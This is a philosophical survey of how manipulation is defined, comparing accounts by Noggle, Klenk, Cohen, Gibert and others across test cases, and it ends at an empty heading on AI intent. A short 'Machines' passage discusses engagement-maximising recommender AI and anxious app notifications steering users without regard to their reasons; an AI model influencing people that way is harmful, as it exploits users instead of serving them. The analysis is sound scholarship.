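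Other theorists treat manipulation as a form of pressure. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with her. They call this manipulation because the doctor neither persuades him nor makes it overwhelmingly difficult to refuse. This suggests a scale on which persuasion exerts no pressure, manipulation some and coercion the most.

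Cohen tests the scale with an example in which a gang member threatens to beat someone up unless he gives up his shoes, and a rich man who likes to toy with people offers him a million dollars for them. The offer may be much harder to resist, but only the threat is coercive. A scale of pressure also doesn't cover listing options in a particular order because people tend to pick the first.

Most of these theorists regard pressure as only one form of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudinow combined trickery and pressure in a 1978 definition of manipulation as an attempt to influence people by deceiving them or playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why trickery and pressure belong together. The word "attempt" also makes intent a requirement. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver also require intent, since in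 their account the manipulator applies pressure in a "deliberate and calculated way".

### Failing to respond to reasons

Gorin and Massimo Renzo think that what manipulative influences have in common is a bad relation to the target's reasons. In the 2018 definition that Cohen reproduces, Gorin says that A manipulates B if and only if A deliberately and non-coercively influences B to do something and at least one of these conditions holds:

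1. A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. A believes that B has sufficient reason, but this isn't what motivates A.
3. B's sufficient reason does motivate A, but A deliberately leads B to act on some other reason.
4. A uses means that don't reliably track reasons, such as background music or a powerful default.

This definition accounts for James, who meets one of the first two conditions whatever he believes about Jacques's reasons. But it is only partly a definition by method, because A has to act deliberately and only the last condition can be checked without knowing what A believes or wants. That condition is also too broad, since a friendly pat on the shoulder of a discouraged colleague doesn't reliably track reasons either.

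Renzo's 2025 definition requires manipulators to intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, with the aim of making those people fall short. People can fall short by not doing what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Renzo denies that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, because the manipulator depends on that reasoning. Iago's plan works only because Othello draws conclusions from the handkerchief. The clause about wrong reasons can also cover Tonya's friend, if he inflates her fear and she does the right thing because of it.

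The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that "reasons" can mean several things. Once Jacques lost his faith, his belief about the meaning of life gave him a subjective reason to die, but if that belief was false, he had no objective reason to. James interfered with Jacques's response to reasons in the objective sense but not in the subjective one, so Renzo's verdict depends on which sense Renzo means.

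### Noggle's theory of mistakes

In a 2025 book, Noggle argues instead that trickery and pressure are alike because both work by inducing mistakes. A trick induces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or excessive guilt. Pressure induces an akratic choice, one that goes against the chooser's own judgement of what is best. A parent makes this second kind of mistake by buying ice cream to stop a child's whining while thinking it would be better to hold out.

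The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the theory as saying that manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake. That wording does not require intent, so it seems to include the sincere false alarm about the water, which gives the neighbours a mistaken belief. In an earlier article, from 2020, Noggle described trickery and pressure as attempts to get the target to make a mistake, which would exclude the woman's alarm.

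Cohen criticises the 2020 version's treatment of pressure with an example from Barnhill. A couple are discussing whether to go camping when the partner who wants to go calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer, and the other partner correctly decides that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. This looks like manipulative pressure, but giving in to it wasn't a mistake. In another of Cohen's examples, a man is dithering between two options but is bound to choose the better one for him eventually. A friend hurries and irritates him until he shouts that he'll take it, which is again a good choice.

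Noggle could answer that the camping enthusiast changed the situation instead of interfering with the partner's mind, much as Rudinow's malingerer left the psychiatrist no choice. A theory of psychological manipulation could set both cases aside, though Cohen doubts that anyone can draw this distinction clearly. The ditherer is a harder case to answer, because the pressure works by making him uncomfortable. He may have chosen for a bad reason, to make the discomfort stop, but that would be a flaw in his reasoning, and he still wouldn't have acted against his better judgement.

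### Klenk's account of careless influence

Baron's combination of intent and recklessness left open what manipulators are reckless about. Klenk's answer is that they don't care whether their method shows the target any reasons. In the definition that Klenk gave in 2021, someone acts manipulatively if and only if:

- (a) they aim for the target to do, think or feel something through some method; and
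- (b) they disregard whether this method reveals to the target whatever reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Condition (b) is about why the manipulator chose the method. Manipulators would have chosen it even if it hadn't shown the target any reasons to act, though they needn't be conscious of this. They may still care a great deal whether the target has good reasons. A father who gets a small child to bed with a story about a monster knows that the child has good reason to sleep. He tells the story because it works, so he is acting manipulatively. Klenk says much the same about officials who nudge people for their own good without trying to give them any insight.

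Klenk's definition doesn't require an aim to mislead. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk 2022) compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar needs a view of what is true, and a manipulator under Noggle's 1996 definition needs a view of which emotions would be faulty. A manipulator under Klenk's definition needs no such view, so a toddler who whines for ice cream can qualify. Egon, who thinks other people are at their best when they serve him, can also qualify because he lies and flatters without caring whether this shows them any reason to serve him.

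Klenk's definition doesn't require a bad result, since both conditions concern the manipulator. A father whose guilt trip fails has still acted manipulatively, and Tonya's friend may have done so even though Tonya is better off. Klenk doesn't regard manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects it is often permissible with young children.

The account also handles the cases that other definitions could not. The colleague who encourages an alcoholic to drink hides nothing, but he does whatever is likely to make her relapse. James gives Jacques good arguments, but would presumably have given him bad ones if they had been more effective.

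Condition (a) is an intent requirement, although almost all deliberate persuasion meets it. Condition (b) also describes the influencer's attitude, so two people can use the same method while only one of them is manipulative. Klenk's account is means-based because it specifies what the manipulator is careless about, but nobody can apply it by examining the method alone.

The greatest weakness of Klenk's definition is its breadth. He accepts that very many commercial dealings count as manipulation, because sellers don't usually aim to reveal buyers' reasons, and he replies that manipulation isn't always a problem. On his definition, even coercion may be a kind of manipulation that also involves things like force. But the definition seems to include acts that hardly anyone would call manipulative, even if the word doesn't imply wrongdoing. For example, an applicant might wear a suit to an interview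 because it makes a good impression, and would wear it whether or not it revealed a reason to hire her. Someone might wear cologne on a date for much the same reason.

#### Careless but honest speakers

Someone can speak without checking the facts and still not meet Klenk's definition, despite the word "careless". Suppose the woman who warns her neighbours about the water has relied on gossip and never asked for a test result. She is careless about evidence, but she doesn't meet condition (b), because she mentions the poison as what she believes is a reason not to drink and wants her neighbours to see that reason. A campaigner who spreads the same rumour because it brings people to meetings, and who would spread it whether or not the water was poisoned, does meet it. The two might use exactly the same words. Someone who repeats the rumour idly, without wanting to influence anybody, doesn't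 meet condition (a).

Klenk later described manipulation as "negligence in revealing reasons", which makes this less clear. A doctor who sincerely tries to inform her patients can still be negligent, for example if she muddles the risks of an operation because she hasn't prepared. If that counted, manipulation would include incompetence. It is better to ask, as Klenk did in 2021, whether she would have chosen the same method even if it revealed no reasons.

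Klenk's definition is harder to accept when it is applied to honest people who choose their words for effect. An estate agent might say only true and relevant things about a house, but say them because they bring in offers, and she would use the smell of fresh bread instead if that worked better. By Klenk's definition she is acting manipulatively, even though buyers learn something useful from everything she says.

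#### Machines

Klenk applies the account to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users messages called "Mindful Moments". Under his definition, the messages are manipulative if the designers would have sent them whether or not the messages showed users any reason to be mindful, for example because they keep people using the app, but not if the designers chose them to point out such reasons. Users would see the same message in both cases, so an investigator would need evidence about how the company chose it, such as what the company measured when it compared different versions.

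Software that makes its own selections is harder to classify. *Defining Manipulation*, a chapter of Sunstein's 2025 book, describes a platform whose AI learns which videos each user is most likely to click on, from tennis to the latest conspiracy theory, to maximise engagement. If the AI selects videos only by expected clicks, it takes no account of reasons. The same is true of a thermostat, so this is not enough to meet Klenk's definition, which also requires the AI to have aims.

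Klenk suggested in 2021 that most AI systems couldn't comprehend causes, let alone reasons, and that this was in principle an obstacle to their influencing people without manipulating them. The argument applies better to a simple recommender system than to a current language model, which can explain a person's reasons in detail. But this ability doesn't show that the model's output is aimed at explaining reasons.

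The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead suggests calling an algorithm manipulative if its designer took too little care to keep it from influencing people manipulatively. This would cover the anxious notifications if the designer should have guarded against them.

Klenk later distinguished manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour. For Klenk, someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello would have been manipulated even if Iago had been a cyborg, but not if a bad dream had made him suspicious. People's behaviour can therefore be manipulated even when the technology influencing them has no aims. This solves the problem of machine intentions, but it requires a moral judgement that the 2021 definition avoided, because somebody has to decide what users are entitled to before finding that they have suffered an injustice.

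### The view that no definition is possible

Some philosophers have concluded from these counterexamples that manipulation can't be defined. In 1995 Felicia Ackerman argued that the word has "combinatorial vagueness". People associate manipulation with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and being unethical. No single feature is necessary or sufficient, and it is vague which combinations are enough.

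Cohen develops this into a theory. He regards manipulation as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. The more of the features an influence has, the closer it is to a typical case. Cohen lists ten. Four concern the influencer: the kind of intention, its intensity, whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake, and whether the target becomes a pawn in a grand plan. Another four concern the method, which may get into the target's head, exploit a psychological vulnerability, bypass or subvert rational control, or lack transparency. The remaining two are the effect on the target and how unexpected the influence is in the situation. This last feature may explain why wearing a suit to an interview seems innocent, since everyone expects applicants to dress up.

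Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that the image of operating a machine holds the cluster together. On his account, people perceive an influence as manipulation when they see it this way, which he calls "mechanification". Ordinary conversation mixes argument with other kinds of influence, and usually nobody remarks on it. But if some aspects of the influence gradually change, it eventually crosses a threshold and begins to look like operating a machine. In one of his examples, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then approaches the father in front of his children. The father gives money in accordance with his own values and makes no mistake, but the beggar has handled him like a machine.

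Cohen's best argument is that people need a sense of what manipulation is before they can apply a definition. He imagines that David advises Dina to go to a party because she would meet useful people there. The advice is good, but David is really hoping she will bring a friend he is interested in. His motive would hardly matter if Dina had asked for his opinion, but he would seem manipulative if he had sought her out knowing she was attracted to him. Gorin's conditions don't mention who started the conversation, so readers have to notice for themselves that it matters.

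This doesn't prove that no definition could work, since a better one might mention such things. Cohen also relies on verdicts that he expects some readers to dispute. His account gives little help with hard cases because it assigns no weights to the ten features. Two people could agree about every feature of the pictures on cigarette packets and still disagree about whether the government is working smokers like a machine. But the account does explain why the debate has lasted so long. If intention, method and result all contribute to the concept, theorists who define manipulation by only one of them will keep finding cases where the others seem to matter more.

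Noggle still defends a definition. The Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled an exchange between him and Cohen for September 2026 and comments by four other authors for March 2027.

### Managing without a precise definition

Barnhill argued in 2022 that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature of an influence that "sparks the charge of manipulation" and asking whether that feature is a problem. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, summarise her worry that philosophers could get bogged down in definitions. Critics might object that the anxious notifications cause distress, that users can't tell why they receive them, or that they waste time. Each complaint needs different evidence and a different remedy, and the company could act on any of them without deciding whether the notifications are manipulative.

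This works less well when a rule already contains the word, because someone then has to interpret it. Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but he proposes a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that. In 2016 he suggested that an effort to influence people's choices is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". He deliberately left "sufficiently" open. As Cohen observes, prevailing norms determine how much reflection is sufficient, so people with different norms will apply the definition differently.

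### Verdicts on the six test cases

The table applies Noggle's 1996 definition, Tarsney's definition by effect, the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, and Klenk's 2021 definition. Tarsney wrote his definition for AI systems, so the table extends it to people.

| Case | Intent: Noggle | Effect: Tarsney | Method: hidden influence | Method: Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Iago deceives Othello | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
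| 2. The guilt trip that fails | Yes, if the father thinks that much guilt is excessive | No | No | Yes, if he would have said it whether or not it showed a reason to visit |
| 3. The sincere false alarm | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4. The anxious notifications | No | Yes, if informed users would choose to spend less time online | Yes, if users couldn't easily find out how they work | Yes for designers who cared only about engagement; for the algorithm, only if it has aims |
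| 5. Pictures on cigarette packets | No, if officials think the fear fits the danger | No, if informed smokers would choose to quit | No | Only if officials didn't care whether the pictures bring the danger home |
| 6. Tonya's friend | Only if he makes her feel more than he thinks is warranted | No | Only if she doesn't notice | Only if he would have used any feeling that worked |

The definitions agree without qualification only about Iago, who has a malicious purpose, hides what he is doing and ruins his victim. They disagree about the failed guilt trip because Noggle and Klenk judge the attempt, while the other two definitions, as applied here, require the influence to succeed.

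The false alarm counts as manipulation only under Tarsney's definition, under which the woman's sincerity is irrelevant. It doesn't count under the hidden-influence definition because she hides nothing. Her sincerity is almost as strong a reason not to call the false alarm manipulation under Klenk's definition as under Noggle's, although Klenk's is supposed to be about method.

Whether the notifications count as manipulation depends on whether there has to be a manipulator. Noggle's definition excludes them because no one is trying to lead users astray. Tarsney's includes them because it depends only on the effect on users' choices. The hidden-influence definition also includes them, unless "machinations" are essential and so require a schemer.

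The two definitions by method can also disagree about the cigarette packets. The pictures are in plain view, so they aren't hidden influence. But if officials chose them only because they reduce sales, without caring whether they help smokers appreciate the danger, they are manipulative under Klenk's definition. Tonya's friend may likewise be acting manipulatively even if she sees exactly what he is doing and later thanks him for it.

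## Whether manipulation can be defined neutrally

Many verdicts on the six test cases depend on somebody's standards. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, a guilt trip is manipulative only if the father thinks his child ought to feel less guilt than he is trying to cause. Under Tarsney's, the verdict on the cigarette packets depends on what well-informed smokers would choose. People who dislike a verdict can therefore dispute the standard behind it. Whether their objection is fair depends on what they expect of a neutral definition. They may want it to leave open whether manipulation is wrong, to contain no evaluative terms, or to give the same verdict whichever side is speaking.

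### Whether manipulation is wrong by definition

The simplest moralised definition is that manipulation is wrongful influence other than coercion. Few philosophers accept it. Allen Wood argued against such definitions in 2014, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He thinks moral arguments should identify "objective facts about a situation" that give us good reasons to condemn or approve of something, instead of appealing to our feelings or unargued intuitions. Words like "coercion", "manipulation" and "exploitation" can refer to such facts, he argues, only if we use them in a non-moralised sense.

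Suppose two people disagree about whether Tonya's friend did wrong when he played on her feelings, and one of them says that he manipulated her. If "manipulated" is a non-moralised term, the claim draws attention to something he did, such as exaggerating the danger she was in. The other person can check whether he did it and then consider how much it matters. If "manipulated" means "wrongfully influenced", nobody can show that he manipulated her without first showing that he did wrong, which is what they disagree about.

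Wood's example of a moralised definition is that murder is wrongful homicide. That definition causes less trouble, because people can agree to call a killing a homicide while disagreeing about whether it was wrong. There is no equally well-established neutral word for what Irving does to Tonya. "Influence" is too broad, since it includes telling her the truth.

Wood's argument allows definitions that help explain why manipulation has a bad reputation, for example by linking it to deception, which people have separate reasons to dislike. Most definitions philosophers have proposed are of this kind. Klenk's later account of manipulated behaviour is closer to the kind Wood opposes, because an observer has to find an injustice before calling behaviour manipulated.

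In 2021, Noggle described two ways of building a theory of manipulation. One, which he associates with Baron, treats people's disapproval of manipulation as a fact that a good theory has to explain. The other, which he associates with Wood, uses "manipulation" as a purely descriptive term and examines the morality of manipulation separately. The choice affects what counts as a counterexample. If a definition classifies wearing a suit to an interview as manipulation, a theorist taking the first approach has reason to think the definition is faulty, since hardly anyone disapproves of wearing a suit. A theorist taking the second can keep the definition and conclude that some manipulation is harmless.

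The moralised definition, on which manipulation is wrongful influence, has trouble with the case of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would say both that he manipulated her and that he was right to do it, which is a contradiction under this definition. Someone could insist that he acted wrongly even though he saved the city, but the Stanford Encyclopedia finds this as unappealing as Kant's position that lying is always wrong. A more promising response is to define manipulation as influence that is pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is always some moral reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh. That fits the interrogator, but it fails if some manipulation has nothing wrong with it at all.

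Plays that work on an audience's emotions and feints in sport may be harmless manipulation of this sort. On Baron's mixed view, there is a presumption against manipulation, but it lapses completely in settings like the theatre. Where it doesn't lapse, Baron holds that manipulation is pro tanto wrong. Parmer, in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, draws the same line by separating exemptions, which undercut an objection, from exceptions, which outweigh it. A footballer who sends the goalkeeper the wrong way has an exemption, while the interrogator has at most an exception.

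### Cohen's claim that manipulation is not even typically bad

Cohen also rejects the presumption. According to the publisher's description, Cohen (2025) presents manipulation as often morally bad but not inherently so, and the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his stronger claim that it is "not even typically bad". He thinks it seems bad only because the most extreme examples are bad. His examples of manipulation include calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can go well, and many of the ways people get past awkwardness and misunderstanding.

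In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong. If it were, every case would have to contain something that makes it wrong, and he argues that none of the candidates, including deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also finds it implausible that manipulation is bad in itself, even without being wrong, because it is so indispensable to a good human life. He describes it as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would be useless or make things worse.

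The last inference is doubtful, because people can need things that are bad in themselves. Surgery requires cutting the patient, but the cut is still an injury, and a treatment that worked without one would be better. To show that manipulation is different, Cohen would have to show that a good life would include it even if people could manage without it. The philosopher Sarah Buss's example of romantic love comes nearer to showing this. She argues that love often involves behaviour we could aptly call manipulation, and may even require it. Few people would want a courtship without any charm or mystery, even if exchanging accurate information would lead to the same marriage.

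"Typically" is also ambiguous. Suppose that in one week a man tells two misleading stories to get favours, nags his sister once, and uses a joke or a compliment 27 times to put someone at ease. If the jokes and compliments count as manipulation, 90% of his manipulations are harmless. If they don't, he has manipulated people three times, each time objectionably. His behaviour is the same either way, and only the boundary of "manipulation" differs. Cohen may well be right that manipulation is mostly harmless if jokes and compliments like these count. But in his own theory, an influence is more typical of manipulation the more features it has such as exploiting a psychological vulnerability and lacking transparency, and a case with nearly all of them looks like Iago's.

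In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle allows that the concept of manipulation is fuzzy enough for a broad, neutral definition to be coherent and not clearly incorrect. He objects that such a definition leaves out part of what people usually mean, since they normally call an influence manipulation partly to criticize it. He adds that a theorist who adopts a neutral definition still has to explain why the wrongful instances are wrong.

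### Gibert's view that manipulation adds no wrong of its own

Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, the wrong is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights". She calls this the Reductive View. According to her 2023 article, whose opening appears in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), most philosophers think instead that the features that make wrongful manipulation wrong can be described without mentioning any other wrong. The standard version of their view appeals to what manipulation does to the target's practical reasoning.

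Iago, for instance, lies to Othello and destroys his marriage. On Gibert's view, his manipulation is not a further wrong beyond the rights he infringed. The footballer's feint infringes nobody's rights, so on her view it isn't wrong. Noggle asked in 1996 what makes non-deceptive manipulation wrong, if deceptive manipulation is wrong because it is deceptive. Gibert's view suggests that it could infringe a different right in each case.

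But Gibert has to find a right for every clear case, and we must have some independent reason to believe in that right. The colleague who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink doesn't lie to her or force her to do anything. One possible right, that nobody use her addiction against her, looks very much like a right against manipulation under another name.

In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer objects that Gibert's counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people disagree about whether manipulative tactics are acceptable. Gibert's intuition that they are acceptable therefore won't convince anyone who starts with the opposite intuition. This objection is reasonable for lawyers who play on a jury's fears, but less convincing for games, since few football supporters would condemn feints.

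Renzo, who has also criticised Gibert's view, thinks manipulation does have a wrong of its own. Because manipulators rely on the target's reasoning, he concludes that manipulation is a special way of using someone as a means, in which the manipulator takes over the person's ability to act for reasons and turns it against them. In his view, this applies even to well-meant manipulation, since Tonya's friend makes her happiness his goal but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

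Gibert could reply that Renzo has only identified one more right, a right to direct one's own reasoning. They would then disagree about whether that right covers anything besides manipulation. If it also forbids, say, drugging someone to cloud their judgement, it is independent of manipulation in the way Gibert needs.

Gibert has argued that we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. If she is right, a definition doesn't have to explain why manipulation is wrong, and theorists can make it as neutral as they like without losing anything of moral importance. On Renzo's view, a definition could sort every case correctly and still miss why people object to manipulation. His own definition isn't moralised in Wood's sense, since it leaves open whether a particular manipulation is wrong on balance. But it mentions responding adequately to reasons, and "adequately"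 is an evaluative term.

### An argument that evaluative terms are unavoidable

One can defend the use of such terms with an argument in three premises:

1. A definition of manipulation has to separate it from other influence, including innocent influence that gives people no reasons, such as dressing up for an interview.
2. To do this, it needs a standard of good belief, emotion or decision, which manipulated people fall short of.
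3. Such standards are evaluative.

Any adequate definition of manipulation is therefore partly evaluative. This is compatible with Wood's position, because a definition can contain norms without making manipulation wrong. Galletti (2024), in *Etica della manipolazione*, separates the descriptive question of what manipulation is from the question of when it is unacceptable, but still answers the descriptive question with a definition based on norms.

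#### Dropping the distinction

David Buss uses "manipulation" for almost any influence. The argument's first premise doesn't hold for the word in this sense, so the argument doesn't apply. One of his papers, *Tactics of Manipulation* (1987), lists reason among the tactics, along with charm, coercion and the silent treatment. Psychologists can use the word this way to record who tries which tactics on whom without deciding which attempts were proper.

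The drawback is that the word no longer distinguishes Iago from someone who tells Othello the truth. Lasswell's definition of propaganda has the same advantage and a similar drawback. This may not matter in a study of how couples influence each other, because the tactics have their own names. But readers unfamiliar with the special usage could easily take a finding that husbands and wives constantly manipulate each other as an accusation.

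#### Hiddenness as a plain fact

Definitions by hidden influence are the best candidates for a counterexample to the second premise, because whether people know what is influencing them is a question of fact. Alan Strudler (2005) suggested that changing someone's behavior counts as manipulation if the process works only as long as that person doesn't know about it. A researcher could test whether a process meets this condition. If a bakery pumps the smell of bread into the street, for example, the researcher could tell half of the passers-by about the pump and see whether they buy less than the others. If the effect disappears among those who know, it depended on ignorance, and the researcher can find this out without any view about how much bread people should buy.

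So the second premise isn't true of every possible definition. The difficulty is finding a factual definition that matches what people call manipulation. Strudler didn't claim that his condition covered every case, and it leaves out nagging. It includes a surprise party, since the guest turns up only because he doesn't know what his friends have arranged. In 1980 the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed a different factual test, under which influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against what the target would otherwise have decided. That test also leaves out nagging, as well as frightening political advertisements that contain no falsehood.

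The definition could add another factual condition for pressure, such as asking again after three refusals. That would include the nagging child, but also a man who tells his brother for the fourth time to see a doctor about a lump. To exclude the man, the definition would have to say that the danger justifies the repetition, so it would again depend on a standard of what is justified. Even Alan Ware, whose 1981 account makes covertness the distinguishing feature of manipulation, added the condition that we would normally hold a moral agent in the manipulator's position morally responsible for the results.

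#### Reporting other people's standards

The third premise is open to doubt because an observer can describe a standard without sharing it. To apply Noggle's 1996 definition to Smith and Jones, the observer needs to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, but doesn't need an opinion on the matter. Smith's use of "should" is evaluative, but an observer who reports Smith's view is describing what Smith thinks.

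The same is true of the target's own standards. A parent who gives in to a child whining for ice cream, while believing it would be better to hold out, has made a mistake by their own standards. An observer who thinks children should have all the ice cream they want could agree that the parent made a mistake by those standards.

Werner's examples show the problems with these definitions. If manipulation is judged by the influencer's standards, Egon never manipulates anyone for his own benefit. If it is judged by the target's, nobody can manipulate a woman into excessive guilt when she thinks she ought to feel guilty about everything. People's standards also change. A man on a diet may think on Monday that he should give up pastries, and on Friday that one a week does no harm. If a baker tempts him on Friday, someone has to decide which of his two judgements to measure his choice against.

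#### Epistemic and moral norms

A definition with an objective standard can't avoid evaluation by reporting what people think, but there are several kinds of evaluation, and not all are moral. A false belief is defective as a belief, and people with different moral views can agree on whether a belief is false. A chemist, for example, can test the neighbours' belief about the water. If manipulation consisted only of giving people false beliefs, political opponents could usually agree on how to apply the definition.

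Emotions are harder to assess. How much fear is appropriate depends on how likely the harm is, which is a factual question, and on how bad it would be, which isn't entirely factual. Whether guilt is appropriate depends directly on moral judgements. In one of Barnhill's examples, a father makes his daughter feel guilty about a trip to Brazil. In another, he makes her feel guilty about embezzling from her employer. Unless the father's opinion settles the matter, an observer with no moral views couldn't tell that the guilt is excessive in the first case and deserved in the second.

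If a father makes his daughter feel guilty about a trip to Brazil, deciding whether he manipulated her requires a moral judgement about her conduct, not his. An observer can decide that the trip wrongs nobody, conclude that the father manipulated her, and still wonder whether he was justified because he couldn't afford the trip. A definition can therefore be non-moralised even though applying it to guilt trips requires moral judgements.

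### Whether "manipulative" is a thick concept

The argument so far has assumed that description and evaluation can be separated. Some philosophers doubt that they always can. The debate is mostly about thick concepts, such as treachery, brutality and courage, which Bernard Williams discussed in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Calling an act brutal both describes and condemns it.

R. M. Hare thought one could always divide such a word into a neutral description and an attitude towards whatever fits it. John McDowell objected in 1981 that the neutral description might not exist. Someone who didn't understand why people admire courage could learn a list of brave acts without knowing what else belonged on it. If "manipulative" is like this, a neutral definition might fit the examples its author had in mind but misclassify new ones.

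The long series of counterexamples to definitions of manipulation is some evidence for McDowell's view, but Cohen can explain it differently. In his account, people have to grasp the image of operating someone like a machine before they can apply a definition, and they can see that a beggar is operating a father without disapproving of it.

Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that behaviour is rude when it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. "Rude" expresses disapproval, yet someone who accepts that an act meets this condition can't deny that it was rude. If "manipulative" works the same way, Noggle can be right that people normally use it as a criticism, and Sunstein can also be right that one can say what counts as manipulative before judging it.

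Another test is whether a speaker can say that someone manipulated others, then deny that this was wrong, without sounding odd. "She manipulated the other players by bluffing, and there was nothing wrong with that" sounds natural as a comment on poker, but "He was cruel to the other players, and there was nothing wrong with that" is much odder. This suggests that "manipulated" usually conveys disapproval without having it as part of its meaning, as Pekka Väyrynen argued in 2013 about many supposedly thick terms. The test depends on intuitions about what sounds natural, and it gives a different result for character. "She is a manipulative person, and there is nothing wrong with that" sounds almost as strange as the sentence about cruelty. A neutral definition is therefore more plausible for single acts than for the trait that Baron regards as a vice.

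### Skwire's objection to Akerlof and Shiller

A definition that leaves open whether manipulation is wrong can still be unfair if people apply it more readily to some groups than to others. In 2015 the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller published *Phishing for Phools*, a book about manipulation and deception in markets. *Reflections on Phishing for phools* summarises their central term, phishing, as getting people to do things that are in the interest of the "phisherman" but not of the target. A phool is anyone who falls for it.

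Applying this requires knowing what is in the target's interest. According to The New York Review of Books, Akerlof and Shiller suggest imagining that people have two kinds of tastes: those that would make their lives better and those that determine what they choose. One of their examples is the pastry chain Cinnabon, which attracts customers with the smell of its pastries and hasn't made the calorie counts easy to find. Another is health clubs, where many members take out expensive monthly contracts although paying for each visit would be cheaper. Their book describes the results as decisions that "no one could possibly want", a phrase quoted in a World Bank blog post.

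Sarah Skwire replied that November in a blog post, *Cinnabon, Caskets, Catfood, and the Tyranny of Experts*. She accused them of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). She suspected that they had no separate evidence of manipulation and had inferred it from choices that looked irrational to them. Econlib (2015) published a similar complaint, that it is demagogic to rely on one person's disgust at another's fatty food. One reader commented there that a latte and a Cinnabon had been the only bright spot in a job that took him through O'Hare airport four times a week.

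The reader's comment is a good answer to "no one could possibly want", but it leaves open whether the smell or the missing calorie counts improperly affected other customers. The health clubs are a stronger example for Akerlof and Shiller because the example doesn't depend on looking down on anyone's taste. A member who pays more for her contract than she would have paid visit by visit would probably call it a mistake herself, unless she bought the contract to make herself go. Even if it was a mistake, one would still have to show that the club caused or exploited it.

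*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation is wrong partly because it replaces the choices of people who are likely to know their own situation with the choices of outsiders who are likely to know less. This is a further reason for caution in declaring that other people's purchases must be the result of manipulation, because the critic is also an outsider and may not know how tired the customer was or what else there was to eat.

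A fairer procedure is to describe the influence before looking at the choice, and then imagine the same influence used to sell a different product to a different class of customer. If pumping out the smell of cinnamon rolls is manipulative, pumping out the smell of expensive sourdough should be too. The procedure doesn't have to find manipulation equally often among rich and poor. Noggle points out that financial and emotional desperation may make people easier to pressure, so the poor may in fact be manipulated more often.

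People can also be too ready to see the weak as manipulators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Patricia Greenspan's observation that people often treat manipulation as characteristic of women, at least in a world where women can't pursue their ends openly. It also quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who suggests that manipulation by prisoners may be a normal response to imprisonment rather than pathological behavior. Prison officers can give orders to get what they want, while prisoners may have to flatter or plead, so an observer who looked only for manipulation would find it mostly among the prisoners, even if the definition were applied evenly.

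### Whether people use the word more readily against opponents

In a study of five nudges, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers asked people to set the examples aside when rating each technique. People who did this even-handedly should have rated a technique the same whichever political side it had served. But their ratings followed their politics, although the combined index can't show how much politics affected their use of the word "manipulative" in particular.

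In other settings, people who judge the same tactic differently according to its aim may not be biased. For example, a leaflet might frighten parents about a disease to get them to vaccinate their children. Someone who thinks the disease is dangerous will find the fear proportionate, while someone who thinks it is trivial will find the fear excessive. If both correctly apply an objective version of Noggle's definition to what they believe, they should reach opposite verdicts on whether the leaflet is manipulative.

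An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking participants whether the leaflet is manipulative and how much fear the disease deserves. If supporters and opponents of vaccination who agreed about fear also agreed about manipulation, the two sides would be using the same standard and disagreeing about the danger. If those who agreed about fear still disagreed about manipulation, each side would be using the word for whatever its opponents do. Better information about the disease could reduce the disagreement only in the first case.

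### What neutrality costs

A non-moralised definition is the easiest of the three kinds of neutral definition to achieve. Anyone who adopts one has to argue separately that a given act of manipulation was wrong, but Wood would regard that as an advantage. "Manipulation" will still sound like an accusation to people who don't know the definition, as "political propaganda" did to the public in *Meese v. Keene*.

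A definition of manipulation can avoid evaluative terms if it is narrower. Suppose an association of charities decides that a fundraising letter is manipulative if it gives a false deadline, hides who sent it, or is the fourth letter to someone who has asked for no more. A clerk could apply this rule without any opinion about charity. But the association made value judgements when it chose which practices to list and set the limit at three letters. The rule would also miss a letter that uses a true story to make pensioners feel terribly guilty, which might be the practice that donors mind most.

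A ban on causing excessive guilt would let the association catch that letter, but its members would have to agree on how much guilt people should feel about not giving. The association could remove the charity's name before members judge a letter, which would stop them from favouring causes they like. They would still need to know what the money was for, since a story about starving children may deserve a stronger response than one about a leaking clubhouse roof. But a member who cares little about the cause may think any guilt is too much.

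## Whether an AI system can intend to manipulate

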